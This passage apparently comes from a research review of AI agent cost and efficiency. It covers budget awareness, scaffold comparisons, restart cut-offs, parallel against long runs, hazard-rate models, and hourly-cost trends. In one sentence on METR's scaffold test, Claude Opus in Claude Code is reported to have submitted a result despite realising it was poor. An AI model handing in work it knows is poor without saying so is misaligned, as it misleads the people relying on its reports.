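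Effort can vary during a run. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, describe a system called Ares that chooses low or high effort for each step, so that an agent doesn't reason at length before a simple step such as opening a file.

### Telling the agent its budget

Agents often aren't told their budget. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave web-search agents a limit on how often they could use each of two tools. One version of the agent got no further information. The other got brief advice on how to use its budget and, after every tool call, a count of the calls used and remaining. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard search questions.

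| Setup | Calls allowed per tool | Correct answers | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No budget messages | 10 | 10.3% | 5.2 cents |
| No budget messages | 30 | 10.5% | 8.0 cents |
| No budget messages | 100 | 12.6% | 9.9 cents |
| Budget messages | 10 | 12.8% | 6.8 cents |

Whether the messages save money depends on the comparison. With the same limit of 10 calls, they raised the cost by 31% because the agent used more of its allowance. Compared with the agent that had a 100-call limit and no messages, the agent with messages was about as accurate and cost 31% less. The messages also improved the tradeoff between cost and accuracy, since the agent got more correct answers for 6.8 cents with them than for 8 cents without them.

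The messages also let the agent benefit from larger limits. Without them, it averaged about 14 searches when allowed 100, often stopping because it concluded that it had an answer or was stuck. Raising the limit above 100 then brought no further gains. Liu and colleagues tested three models on three benchmarks with a limit of 100, and the messages raised accuracy in all nine cases, by 1.0 to 2.6 points. Each gain is small compared with the variation between runs, but chance is unlikely to explain gains in all nine.

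An agent that knows its budget may still misjudge how much of it a task will need. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replayed agents' runs and asked the model after each turn how much more of the budget it would need, or whether success had become impossible. In all four test environments, all five models underestimated this amount more often than they overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, they still mostly predicted success after using 60% of the budget.

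The warnings were still useful. Stopping a run at the model's warning that success was impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Suppose every run costs $1 and half succeed, so a success costs $2. If early stopping halves the cost of each failed run and turns three of every hundred runs from successes into failures, a success costs about $1.56. Early stopping therefore suits a buyer with many tasks, but it would be a mistake in an evaluation meant to find the highest score an agent can reach.

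### Fine-tuning

Small models may need training before budget messages help them much. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on AppWorld, where agents complete everyday requests by writing code. Although the models saw their total and remaining budget on every turn, the untrained versions finished only 19% and 37% of tasks within the budget with 36 steps allowed.

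Ordinary training, which rewarded success regardless of cost, helped somewhat, but the model still spent about the same whatever its budget. Training that penalised overspending worked much better in most cases. Models trained this way made about 1.9 tool calls per step when limited to 10 steps, compared with 1.5 or 1.6 when limited to 32. The model with ordinary training made about one call per step at every limit.

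Letting runs continue past the budget during training helped. One method let runs finish but gave no reward to any that exceeded the budget, and it came within 3.3 points of the best method on average across the experiments. Cutting runs off at the budget left the model 7.6 points behind the best method. When runs were allowed to finish, the model could learn from the actions that had taken it over the budget.

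The improvements carried over to budgets and tasks that the models hadn't seen in training. But Lamb and colleagues trained a separate model for each kind of budget, such as steps or tokens, so the method takes more work to set up than adding a line to the prompt.

Training also has limits. Lin and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to judge whether a task was still feasible, and its accuracy rose from 25.5% to about 90%. But when the model had to estimate a range for the remaining cost, its range included the true figure at most 47% of the time.

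Fine-tuning can also make a model dependent on one scaffold. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models trained on runs from one scaffold scored as much as 29 points lower in another. Testing such a model only in an unfamiliar scaffold would badly understate what it can do.

### Comparing whole scaffolds

Many published comparisons run each scaffold only once, which makes small differences hard to interpret. Liu and Han therefore ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and repeated many of the runs without changing anything. On the 45 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, repeating a run typically changed the outcome of 13% of the problems. Switching scaffolds also changed 13%, while switching models changed 26%. No scaffold was consistently best.

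Some combinations did differ by more than chance would explain. With Qwen3.8-27B on 445 mostly easier problems, OpenCode trailed the other scaffolds by 8 to 9 points. A likely cause is that OpenCode doesn't ask the model to continue when a response hits the length limit. Of the 34 runs that ended that way, 33 failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard problems, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points, although the two were less than 2 points apart on the larger set.

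In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), Nikola Jurkovic tested whether commercial scaffolds lengthen the time horizon. Jurkovic ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared the results with those from METR's usual scaffolds. Opus's usual scaffold was ReAct, a simple loop of actions and results. GPT-5's was Triframe, which generates several possible actions at each step, has the model rate them and carries out the highest-rated one.

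Neither commercial scaffold was clearly better than the one it was compared with. When METR resampled the results many times, Claude Code gave the longer horizon in 50.7% of the samples and Codex in 14.5%. Opus was limited to 8 million tokens per run and GPT-5 to 16 million. Because Claude Code's score was still rising near the limit, Jurkovic repeated its runs with 32 million tokens, and the preliminary estimate hardly changed.

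The commercial scaffolds might do better with more adjustment. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help to a user who didn't exist, and Opus in Claude Code once finished a four-step plan and submitted the result despite realising it was poor. Companies designed these products for people who check in on the work, but nobody does so in METR's tasks. The result is good evidence against a large hidden gain for these two models, but time horizons are too uncertain to rule out a moderate one.

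Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, found that the choice of scaffold made little difference to the overall score on 80 private programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's own scaffold and 50.0% in deepagents, a scaffold that works with any company's models. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's scaffold and 54.4% in deepagents. For Opus, however, the effect varied by type of task. Anthropic's scaffold was 9 points worse than deepagents on repairs to existing software and 24 points better on contest problems. Arjmandi noticed this pattern only after seeing the data, and there were just 19 contest problems, so it needs a fresh test.

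### How much scaffolds change the cost

Scaffolds differed more reliably in cost than in success rate. In Liu and Han's tests, the most expensive scaffold cost less than 10% more than the cheapest with Claude Opus 5.5, but three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash. The scaffold that sent the least text per step wasn't always the cheapest. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code, and the extra steps cost more than the shorter prompts saved.

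*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) reports a much larger difference, with OpenCode using about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another scaffold, Goose, and success rates at most 8 points apart. But Goose's reported totals average only about 550 to 750 tokens per turn. This is too few to cover the instructions and history that a model normally re-reads on every turn, so the totals probably leave out most of that repeated input. Vats and Golev list differences in token accounting among the likely causes of the gap.

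Arjmandi made and corrected an error of this kind. Some companies' software includes cached tokens in input token counts, while other software lists them separately. The first analysis treated all of it the same way, which inflated the recorded spending of most deepagents runs five- to eightfold. After the correction, deepagents cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task as Anthropic's scaffold, and 1.2 times as much as OpenAI's. Even the Anthropic ratio could lie anywhere between 0.7 and 2.3, because 58 runs left no usage record.

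### Where scaffolds matter more

Starace compared three scaffolds on GAIA with five models and found far larger differences in success. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with a scaffold that divides the work among a planner, an actor and a reviewer. These figures exclude runs affected by a fault in Anthropic's software. Counting those runs as failures reduces the gap from 28 points to 14.

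The better scaffolds didn't obviously cost more to run. On the harder questions, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt across the five models, the three-role scaffold 9 and the plan-first scaffold 6. Gemini 3.1 Pro was cheapest and most accurate with the plan-first scaffold, with 86% correct at 23 cents per correct answer.

Two features of the experiment may have widened the gap. ReAct had different tools from the other scaffolds, including a web browser instead of a search tool, so the comparison mixes the effects of tools and structure. Starace also ran every model with reasoning turned off, as did Hu and colleagues, whose combined additions to mini-SWE-agent raised scores on ProgramBench by 6 to 7 points. If a scaffold that plans and reviews partly replaces a model's own reasoning, both experiments would overstate how much it helps models with reasoning turned on. Liu and Han's result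 with reasoning turned off fits this explanation, but nobody has tested it on a large scale.

On some tasks, but not all, scaffolds matter less as models improve. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), scores on SWE-bench Verified ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% across scaffolds for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. Some of that narrowing is unavoidable, because a model that already solves three-quarters of the problems has less room to improve. But on more open-ended programming tasks, Hu and colleagues found that only the stronger models could make good use of a complex scaffold. On the harder GAIA questions, Opus gained the most of the three Claude models, although Starace had predicted that the most capable models would depend least on the scaffold.

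### Writing a new scaffold for each task

If the best scaffold depends on the task and the model, software could choose one each time. In *JIT-Agent*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write a scaffold for each new task, including its memory, planning and choice of tools. Another model then does the task inside that scaffold. The table gives the score and the cost per task for these generated scaffolds and for the highest-scoring of five existing ones.

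| Model doing the task | Benchmark | Generated scaffold | Best existing scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSearchQA | 85.1, $0.066 | 80.4, $0.131 (NanoBot) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | xBench-DS | 82.0, $0.039 | 78.0, $0.075 (NanoBot) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | AgentIF | 63.8, $0.097 | 66.9, $0.114 (Claude Code) |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | DeepSearchQA | 70.3, $0.095 | 74.2, $0.197 (NanoBot) |
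| Qwen3.6-Flash | xBench-DS | 70.0, $0.069 | 63.0, $0.119 (NanoBot) |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | AgentIF | 58.3, $0.078 | 55.4, $0.177 (Claude Code) |

With DeepSeek, the generated scaffold gained 4.7 points on DeepSearchQA's search questions at half the cost. On AgentIF, a set of everyday office tasks, it was cheaper than Claude Code but scored 3.1 points lower. With Qwen, it scored lower on DeepSearchQA and higher on AgentIF, so the results for one model did not hold for the other.

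The generated scaffold was the cheapest of the six in every row, so the evidence for lower cost is clearer than the evidence for better performance at a given cost. Each scaffold was tested at only one level of spending, so it is unknown whether a generated scaffold with twice the budget would have caught up in the two rows where it trailed. The costs per task also exclude the cost of training the model that writes the scaffolds.

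### One shared scaffold or one tuned for each model?

The argument for running every model in the same simple scaffold is that it makes their scores comparable. If one team spends weeks tuning a scaffold for its favourite model and an hour on a rival, the scores partly measure the team's effort. Even careful evaluators tune unevenly. Starace notes that Kwa and colleagues spent two to three engineer-weeks on scaffolds for two of their models and less on the others. A shared scaffold also keeps results comparable over time and takes less work to maintain.

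Testing all models in the same scaffold does little harm when the choice of scaffold hardly affects success. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the scaffold accounted for 0.3% of the variation in outcomes, the model for 2.7% and the task for 32%. Liu and Han cite a similar result from a benchmark called *Agents' Last Exam*, where scores differed by 4.9 points across five scaffolds with one model and by 16.8 points across twelve models in one scaffold.

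But giving every model the same scaffold can still put some at a disadvantage. A model may have learned to work with other tools, or may write responses longer than the scaffold accepts. Simple faults in connecting the scaffold to the benchmark can affect scores even more. In one comparison that Liu and Han describe, a scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a study of 66 configurations in which the ranking of models reversed from one scaffold to another.

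The choice of scaffold should therefore depend on the claim the evaluation is meant to support. A shared scaffold is better for tracking progress or ranking models, provided the evaluators read failed runs and fix obvious faults for each model. It can't establish the best performance a model can achieve. That requires tuning and a record of what the tuning cost. An evaluator who can afford more runs could test each model in both the shared scaffold and the one its developer recommends, and repeat some runs unchanged to measure how much results vary by chance. METR does something similar. It uses its own scaffolds by default and periodically checks whether the commercial ones do better.

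## Is a fixed budget better spent on one long run or many short ones?

With $100 to spend on a task, an evaluator can give all of it to one agent or start ten agents with $10 each. Ten runs offer ten chances of a good start, but none of them can finish work that costs $20. The better plan depends on how an agent's chance of success changes as it spends more, and on whether anyone can tell which of the ten results is right.

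### The cost of stopping and restarting

Let T be the spending at which a run would succeed if nobody stopped it, with T infinite for a run that never would. Suppose the evaluator stops each run at a cut-off τ and starts again from scratch until one succeeds. A run costs T if it succeeds before the cut-off and τ if it doesn't, so its expected cost is E[min(T, τ)], and it succeeds with probability P(T ≤ τ). The cost per success is the first divided by the second:

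cost per success = E[min(T, τ)] / P(T ≤ τ)

A later cut-off raises both the cost of a run and its chance of success. Whether it lowers the cost per success depends on the hazard, which is the chance that a run that hasn't yet succeeded will succeed with its next dollar. The cost per success equals one divided by the average hazard up to the cut-off, weighting each dollar by the share of runs that reach it.

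The answer depends on the hazard, which is the chance that the next dollar produces a success in a run that hasn't yet succeeded. If the hazard is constant at, say, 10% per dollar, a success costs $10 on average wherever the evaluator stops each run. If the hazard falls during a run, later dollars are less likely to produce a success, so restarting early costs less per success. If it rises, long runs cost less per success.

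Few real agents fit just one of these cases for a whole run. An agent that first has to read a large codebase has almost no chance of success in its first dollar, and much later it may run out of ideas. Its hazard then rises before falling, and it is cheapest to cut off the run when the chance of success from another dollar has dropped to the average per dollar so far. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) similarly estimates, along an agent's run, whether more tokens still improve the result faster than a fresh attempt would.

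Suppose that on one task 30% of runs succeed after spending $1, another 30% succeed after spending $10, and the rest never succeed. Stopping every run at $1 costs $1 / 0.3 = $3.33 per success. With a $10 cut-off, the average run costs $7.30, because 30% of runs cost $1 and 70% cost $10. Since 60% of runs succeed, each success costs $7.30 / 0.6 = $12.17. Stopping at $1 and restarting is much cheaper here, but a fixed cost per attempt, such as setting up a machine, would narrow the gap. If that cost exceeded $5.30, the $10 cut-off would be cheaper.

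Now suppose the tasks differ instead of the runs. 30% of tasks always need $1, another 30% always need $10, and the agent can't solve the rest. An evaluator who runs each task once would see the same results as before, with 30% solved by $1 and 60% by $10. But restarts would have very different effects in the two cases.

| Use of $10 per task | Success if runs differ | Success if tasks differ |
|---|---|---|
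| One run of up to $10 | 60% | 60% |
| Up to ten runs of $1 | 97% | 30% |

If the tasks differ, runs with a $1 cut-off still cost $3.33 per success on the first pass, but they never solve the $10 tasks, however many times the evaluator repeats them. An efficient cut-off can therefore lead the evaluator to underestimate what the agent can do.

Repeated runs of the same task show how much failure depends on the task rather than on chance. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's data in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs were unanimous, either all successes or all failures. If the runs had been independent, about 60% of the sets would have been unanimous. A good part of the failure on those tasks therefore comes from the tasks themselves, and restarting can't remove it.

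### Choosing a cut-off in advance

No single cut-off works best for every agent. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) proves this with two simple agents. The first always succeeds just after the cut-off, so restarting it there means it never succeeds. The second either succeeds exactly at the cut-off or never does, so restarts help it whenever the budget covers at least two runs. A run that hasn't succeeded by the cut-off may look the same for both agents.

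One response is to mix run lengths. The Luby schedule, from work on randomised algorithms in 1993, uses runs of 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2 and 4 units, and so on. Its expected time to success is within a logarithmic factor of the best fixed cut-off, even if nobody knows how long success takes. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) tested the schedule on a search guided by a language model, where the best fixed cut-off was between 12 and 24 iterations, depending on the target score. A schedule built on one-iteration units needed 2.8 times the budget of that optimum, because most of its runs were too short to be useful and used up most of the budget. The guarantee assumes that the search can continue indefinitely. Jain and Vedam point out that with a finite budget, the schedule fails on any task that needs a longer run than the longest one it includes.

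Another response is to monitor each run and restart only those that seem likely to fail. Even an accurate monitor can lower the success rate this way. Suppose half of all runs would succeed, and the monitor correctly classifies 90% of the successes and 90% of the failures. It then stops half of all runs, made up of the 45% that would have failed and the 5% that would have succeeded. If the replacement runs never succeed, the overall success rate falls by 5 points, and if 80% of them succeed, it rises by 35 points. Jain and Vedam give the same range for a monitor with 90% accuracy.

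They also examined 194 runs of mini-SWE-agent on 19 programming issues. Restarting seemed to raise one model's success rate by 2.3 points, but the whole gain came from a single failed run. Restarting lowered a second model's success rate by 42 points. None of 103 comparisons met their standard of evidence for saying whether restarting or continuing was better.

The choice also depends on how much work a restart throws away. *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026) interrupted agents with failures and then either resumed the run or started again. After early failures, restarting used 22% less energy per success than resuming, because there was little to redo and fresh runs succeeded more often. After late failures, resuming used 24% less. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the new attempt can keep the old one's code edits but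 not its faulty reasoning.

### One deep run against ten shallow ones

In a June 2026 study, McFadyen and colleagues used their long runs to compare one long run with many short ones at equal total budgets. They counted a task as solved by ten runs if any of the ten had found a correct answer within a tenth of the budget.

| Benchmark | Total budget (tokens) | One run | Ten runs | Budget at which ten runs move ahead |
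|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |

Ten short runs did better than one long run on every benchmark at the full budget, but on the last three the advantage appeared only near the top of the budget range. A short run is long enough for a complete attempt at an exam question. In the last three benchmarks, though, the agent uses tools and builds on earlier steps, so when the total budget is small, a run with a tenth of it ends before making useful progress.

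The two plans had the same budget but didn't necessarily use the same amount of it. Without feedback, 98% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam and all runs on HealthBench ended because the agent kept repeating its answer. Giving such a run ten times the tokens adds little, whereas ten separate runs give the agent ten fresh starts. Part of the gain from parallel runs therefore comes from the agent using more of its budget.

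The HealthBench figure is probably too high. McFadyen and colleagues checked the benchmark's automatic judge against two stronger models and found that it overrated 17% of answers by more than 0.2, on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1, and underrated about as many by the same margin. They argue that these errors cancel out, which is true for an average score. But here a question counts as solved if any of ten runs passes a threshold, so each extra run adds a chance that an overrated answer will pass. The judge for Humanity's Last Exam hardly ever accepted a wrong answer, so the 19-point gain on that benchmark is more trustworthy.

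On all five benchmarks, newer models benefited less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse with ten runs than with one, as did Claude Opus 4.6 on TerminalBench. Each trend is based on six models, and the FrontierMath results on only 12 problems. A model that already solves most tasks in one run also has less room to improve, which could explain smaller gains but not why some models did worse with ten runs. Those models seem to benefit from longer runs, so splitting the budget the same way for every model may understate the newest models' abilities the most.

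Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, offer a statistical account of when repeats pay off. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N runs is roughly

μ + σ × √(2 ln N)

for large N. More runs help only through σ, and ever more slowly. GPT-5.6 Sol scored high with little variation between runs, so repeating it added little. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B varied more and gained more.

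On one task, building a model to classify the nodes of a graph, doubling Qwen's working time from 6 to 12 hours raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7. If scores on 6-hour runs have a standard deviation of about 12 points, the better of two such runs should average about 59 for the same 12 hours of work.

Wang and colleagues also ran ten teams of ten agents in parallel, with the agents in each team sharing notes, and kept the best result. This beat 100 separate agents on 10 of 12 tasks, and beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where they tried one. All of these tasks had an automatic scorer to pick the best result.

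### Repeated submissions and who picks the answer

Agents can also retry within a run by submitting another answer. The next table shows how many points McFadyen and colleagues' agents gained between their first submission and their best cumulative score.

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with oracle feedback | Submissions needed for 90% of the gain (without, with) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 12, 13 |
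| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 4, 3 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 3, 3 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 14, 5 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 3, 3 |

Oracle feedback clearly raised the eventual success rate only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On the exam, agents had no tools to test an answer, so they couldn't have found out on their own that it was wrong. The researchers had left out the multiple-choice questions, which an agent could have solved by elimination. As with parallel runs, newer models tended to gain less from resubmitting on the exam and on TerminalBench, but not on the other benchmarks.

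The gains without feedback can overstate what a user would get, because a run counts as a success if any of its submissions is correct. If an agent submits three different answers, each with an independent 30% chance of being right, it succeeds 66% of the time under this rule, but a user who has to pick one answer blindly succeeds 30% of the time. Scores for ten parallel runs have the same problem. A test suite removes it, and even an imperfect way of choosing can reduce it. In a small pilot, using a language model to pick the best submission recovered much of the difference on some benchmarks.

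*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one sample solves, and found that it rises in a regular way as the number of samples grows. Picking out the correct sample is easiest in fields such as coding and formal proof, where software can check every candidate.

### When single calls beat an agent

Competitive programming has such a check, since an online judge runs every program against hidden tests. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (Dong and Shigida, May 2026) compared three ways of spending up to $2 per problem on 216 problems from the contest site Codeforces. The first called the model repeatedly, asking for a complete solution each time. The second ran SWE-agent, a scaffold that lets the model write, run and debug code. The third split the money among three separate SWE-agent runs.

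Repeated calls solved the most problems at every budget, for every model and at every level of difficulty. They also did best when Dong and Shigida counted calls instead of dollars, so the agents' growing context doesn't fully explain the result. A judge model reviewed the failed agent runs and found some in which the agent kept adjusting a slow algorithm instead of looking for a better one.

The judge may account for part of the difference, because repeated calls could produce dozens of programs and needed only one to pass, whereas an agent run, as the study describes it, ended in one solution. The problems were also self-contained, with no codebase to explore, and SWE-agent was the only scaffold tested, so the result doesn't show that single calls would beat agents at repairing software. It does fit McFadyen and colleagues' finding that short attempts do best where each one is complete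 in itself.

Dong and Shigida also derive a rule for choosing a method under a fixed budget. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, a budget B pays for B/c attempts, and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^(B/c). The best method is therefore the one with the highest value of

−ln(1 − p) / c

The method with the lowest cost per success doesn't always give the best chance of success within a fixed budget. Suppose one method costs $1 per attempt and works 30% of the time, while another costs $3 and works 80% of the time. The first has the lower cost per success, $3.33 against $3.75. But with $3 to spend, three attempts with the first method have a 66% chance of at least one success, while one attempt with the second has an 80% chance. Cost per success counts the money saved when an early attempt works, which doesn't matter to someone who only wants the best chance within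 the budget. When the chance of success per attempt is small, the two measures rank methods the same way.

The same rule can set an agent's cut-off. Dong and Shigida estimated an agent's chance of success on an easy problem at several spending limits, and found that the best limit was finite. The logarithm of the agent's failure rate fell almost linearly as the limit rose, as it would under a constant hazard. On that problem, the exact cut-off probably mattered less than the choice between an agent and single calls.

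### Do agents have a half-life?

A different constant-hazard model has shaped much of the discussion about long tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a fixed chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then halves with every additional half-life h:

P(success) = 0.5^(t/h)

This hazard is the chance of failing as the task gets longer in human time, whereas the hazard in the restart formula is the chance of succeeding as spending grows. A chance of failure that falls as an agent progresses is a reason to let it continue, but a falling chance of success per dollar is a reason to stop.

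Ord explained this by describing a long task as a chain of steps, in which failing any one step fails the whole task. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete an eight-hour task once in 256 attempts. If someone could check each hour's work and have only the failed hours redone, the agent would need about two attempts at each hour's work, or 16 hours in all. On this model, a budget is much better spent on checking along the way than on retrying a long task from scratch.

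The model predicts that an agent's 80% time horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. People didn't fit. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so the model implies a success rate of 0.4% at 12 hours, but the actual rate was above 20%. (Ord's paper gives the prediction as 6.25%, which is the model's value for six hours.)

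In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard after a reanalysis of METR's data with a Weibull curve:

P(success) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the scale and k the shape. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls with task length if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. The fitted k was below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people. A k below 1 is also consistent with Kwa and colleagues' finding that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A constant hazard would make them about three times shorter, while values of k between roughly 0.6 and 0.8 give the observed range.

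The choice of curve matters most for tasks much shorter or longer than the agent's 50% horizon. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *on economics of a s i agents*, considers an agent with a five-hour horizon. On a 40-hour task, a constant hazard implies 256 attempts per success, while a Weibull curve with k = 0.7 implies about 20. On a 15-minute task, the Weibull curve gives a lower success rate than the constant hazard, 92% compared with 97%. The post estimates that when a person has to review every attempt, the reviewing often costs more than the computing, which makes plans with many retries less attractive. METR's usual logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, and Ord notes that the two differ twentyfold on the 99% horizon.

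However, the hazard can seem to fall across tasks even if agents don't become less likely to fail as they work. Suppose half of the tasks of each length have a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half have one of eight hours. The agent then succeeds on 58% of one-hour tasks and 25% of eight-hour tasks. A constant hazard that matched the first figure would predict about 1% for the second. The hazard is constant within every task, but it seems to fall because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier kind. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the original paper.

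Zhao proves that the problem is general. A Weibull curve with k below 1 is compatible with hazards that fall, stay constant or rise within each task, and more data of the same kind wouldn't show which. Repeated runs can help, as they did in the $1 and $10 example. If the hazard is constant within tasks, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk of failure as one run of a two-hour task, so the chance that both short runs succeed should equal the chance that the long one does. If the chance for the short runs is higher, the hazard rises within tasks, and if it is lower, the hazard falls.

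Zhao applied this test to METR's runs and found no model with a clearly falling hazard. For the five strongest models in METR's first data release, the results suggested that the hazard doesn't fall and may rise. For the second release, the results depended on how METR had obtained the human times. When only tasks that people had been timed on were included, none of the ten strongest models gave a clear result.

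The test assumes that repeated runs of the same task are independent, and that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks. It also treats a one-hour task as the first hour of a longer one. If long tasks are harder per minute, the same pattern would appear even if errors didn't build up during a run. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to run the same task at several lengths, and METR's data don't include such runs.

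## Are agents improving only because more is spent on each task?

METR's time horizons have grown exponentially, but the cost of reaching them may have grown just as fast. Developers can spread the cost of training a model over all its users, but every run adds its own token costs. If, as horizons grow, the cost of a run keeps rising as a share of what a person would charge for the same task, agents will eventually be able to do tasks that nobody would pay them to do because a person would charge less.

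### Ord's hourly cost

In December 2025, Ord raised this worry in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* Over the seven years of METR's trend, model size grew about 4,000-fold and the number of tokens generated per task grew about 100,000-fold. Efficiency gains offset part of this, but Ord thought the cost of the best performance had probably still risen exponentially.

A rising cost per task isn't a problem in itself. If agents complete tasks three times as long each year for three times the money, their cost relative to people's stays the same. Ord therefore proposed tracking an hourly cost, which is the cost of a task at the model's 50% time horizon divided by the length of that horizon. The hours are those a person would need, so an agent that costs $20 to run on a two-hour task has an hourly cost of $10, even if it finishes in ten minutes.

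METR's total spending couldn't supply these figures, because METR runs models until their performance levels off and sometimes far beyond that point. Ord instead used a chart from METR's GPT-5 evaluation that shows how each model's time horizon grows with spending. If h(x) is the horizon a model reaches when it spends x on a task, then

hourly cost = x / h(x)

On a chart with logarithmic axes, points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1. For each model, Ord found the line that just touches the curve. The point of contact, which Ord calls the sweet spot, has the lowest hourly cost. The elasticity there is 1, so 1% more spending lengthens the horizon by 1%. (Ord also describes it as the point where marginal returns begin to diminish, but on an S-shaped curve that happens earlier. The average return keeps rising until the marginal return has fallen to the same level.)

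Ord marks the start of the plateau with a saturation point, where the elasticity has dropped to 0.1. Beyond it, 10% more spending adds less than 1% to the horizon. Ord acknowledges that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

The table compares some of the hourly costs Ord obtained with the $120 hourly cost of a human software engineer in METR's chart.

| Model | Point on the curve | Hourly cost | Share of human cost |
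|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Sweet spot | $0.40 | 0.3% |
| Grok 4 | Sweet spot | $0.40 | 0.3% |
| Grok 4 | Start of final plateau | $13 | 11% |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | $13 | 11% |
| GPT-5 | Two-hour tasks | $120 | 100% |
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 | 33% |
| o3 | 90-minute tasks | $350 | 292% |

At GPT-5's rates, a 45-minute task costs about $10 and a two-hour task about $240. Making its horizon 2.7 times as long therefore took nearly 25 times the money, an average elasticity of about 0.3. A 90-minute task would cost $525 with o3, which would fail half the time, and $180 with the engineer.

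Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, at both the sweet spot and the saturation point. Ord considered this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially and that unsustainable spending was driving part of METR's trend. If so, practical uses of agents would fall increasingly behind the headline horizons.

Ord also listed several weaknesses in the analysis. It covered only a few models, METR had apparently estimated the prices of OpenAI's models from those of o1, and some curves jumped at the end. Ord hadn't calculated a trend line or plotted hourly cost against release date.

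The missing dates are a serious gap because higher costs for models with longer horizons don't establish that newer models cost more. METR published its result for Grok 4 three months after its result for o3, but Grok 4's lowest hourly cost was a hundredth of o3's and no higher than that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model.

### Longer tasks or a larger share of human cost

Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, separates two reasons why agents might use more computation. They may be doing longer tasks, which would also cost more if people did them, or they may be spending more relative to what a person would cost. If w is the human hourly wage, the second quantity is

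cost ratio = x / (w × h)

This is Ord's hourly cost divided by the wage, so the two agree on what to measure and disagree about how it has changed.

Suppose one model completes tasks that take a person one hour for $3, and its successor completes four-hour tasks for $12. Spending per task has quadrupled, but if the person is paid $120 per hour, each model costs 2.5% as much as the person would. Greenblatt doesn't count this as progress from inference scaling, because developers could repeat it without making agents more expensive relative to people. If the successor needed $120 for the four-hour task, the ratio would have risen to 25%, and another tenfold rise would make the agent more expensive than the person.

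Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 had been of the repeatable kind, with exceptions such as AI systems reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. However, the post's curves used invented data, so they illustrated the question but were not evidence for an answer. When Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published the post on its site, a reader suggested testing the idea by checking whether inference costs double faster than time horizons do.

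In a reply to Greenblatt, Ord pointed out that the curves of horizon against spending rise even faster at low budgets than Greenblatt had assumed. Some horizons seemed to grow as the fifth power of spending or more. Ord also noted that newer OpenAI models didn't beat older ones at every budget. In METR's token chart, o1 did better than o3 and GPT-5 at small budgets. Even where one model's curve lay entirely above another's, the better model could have higher hourly costs at its sweet spot and saturation point.

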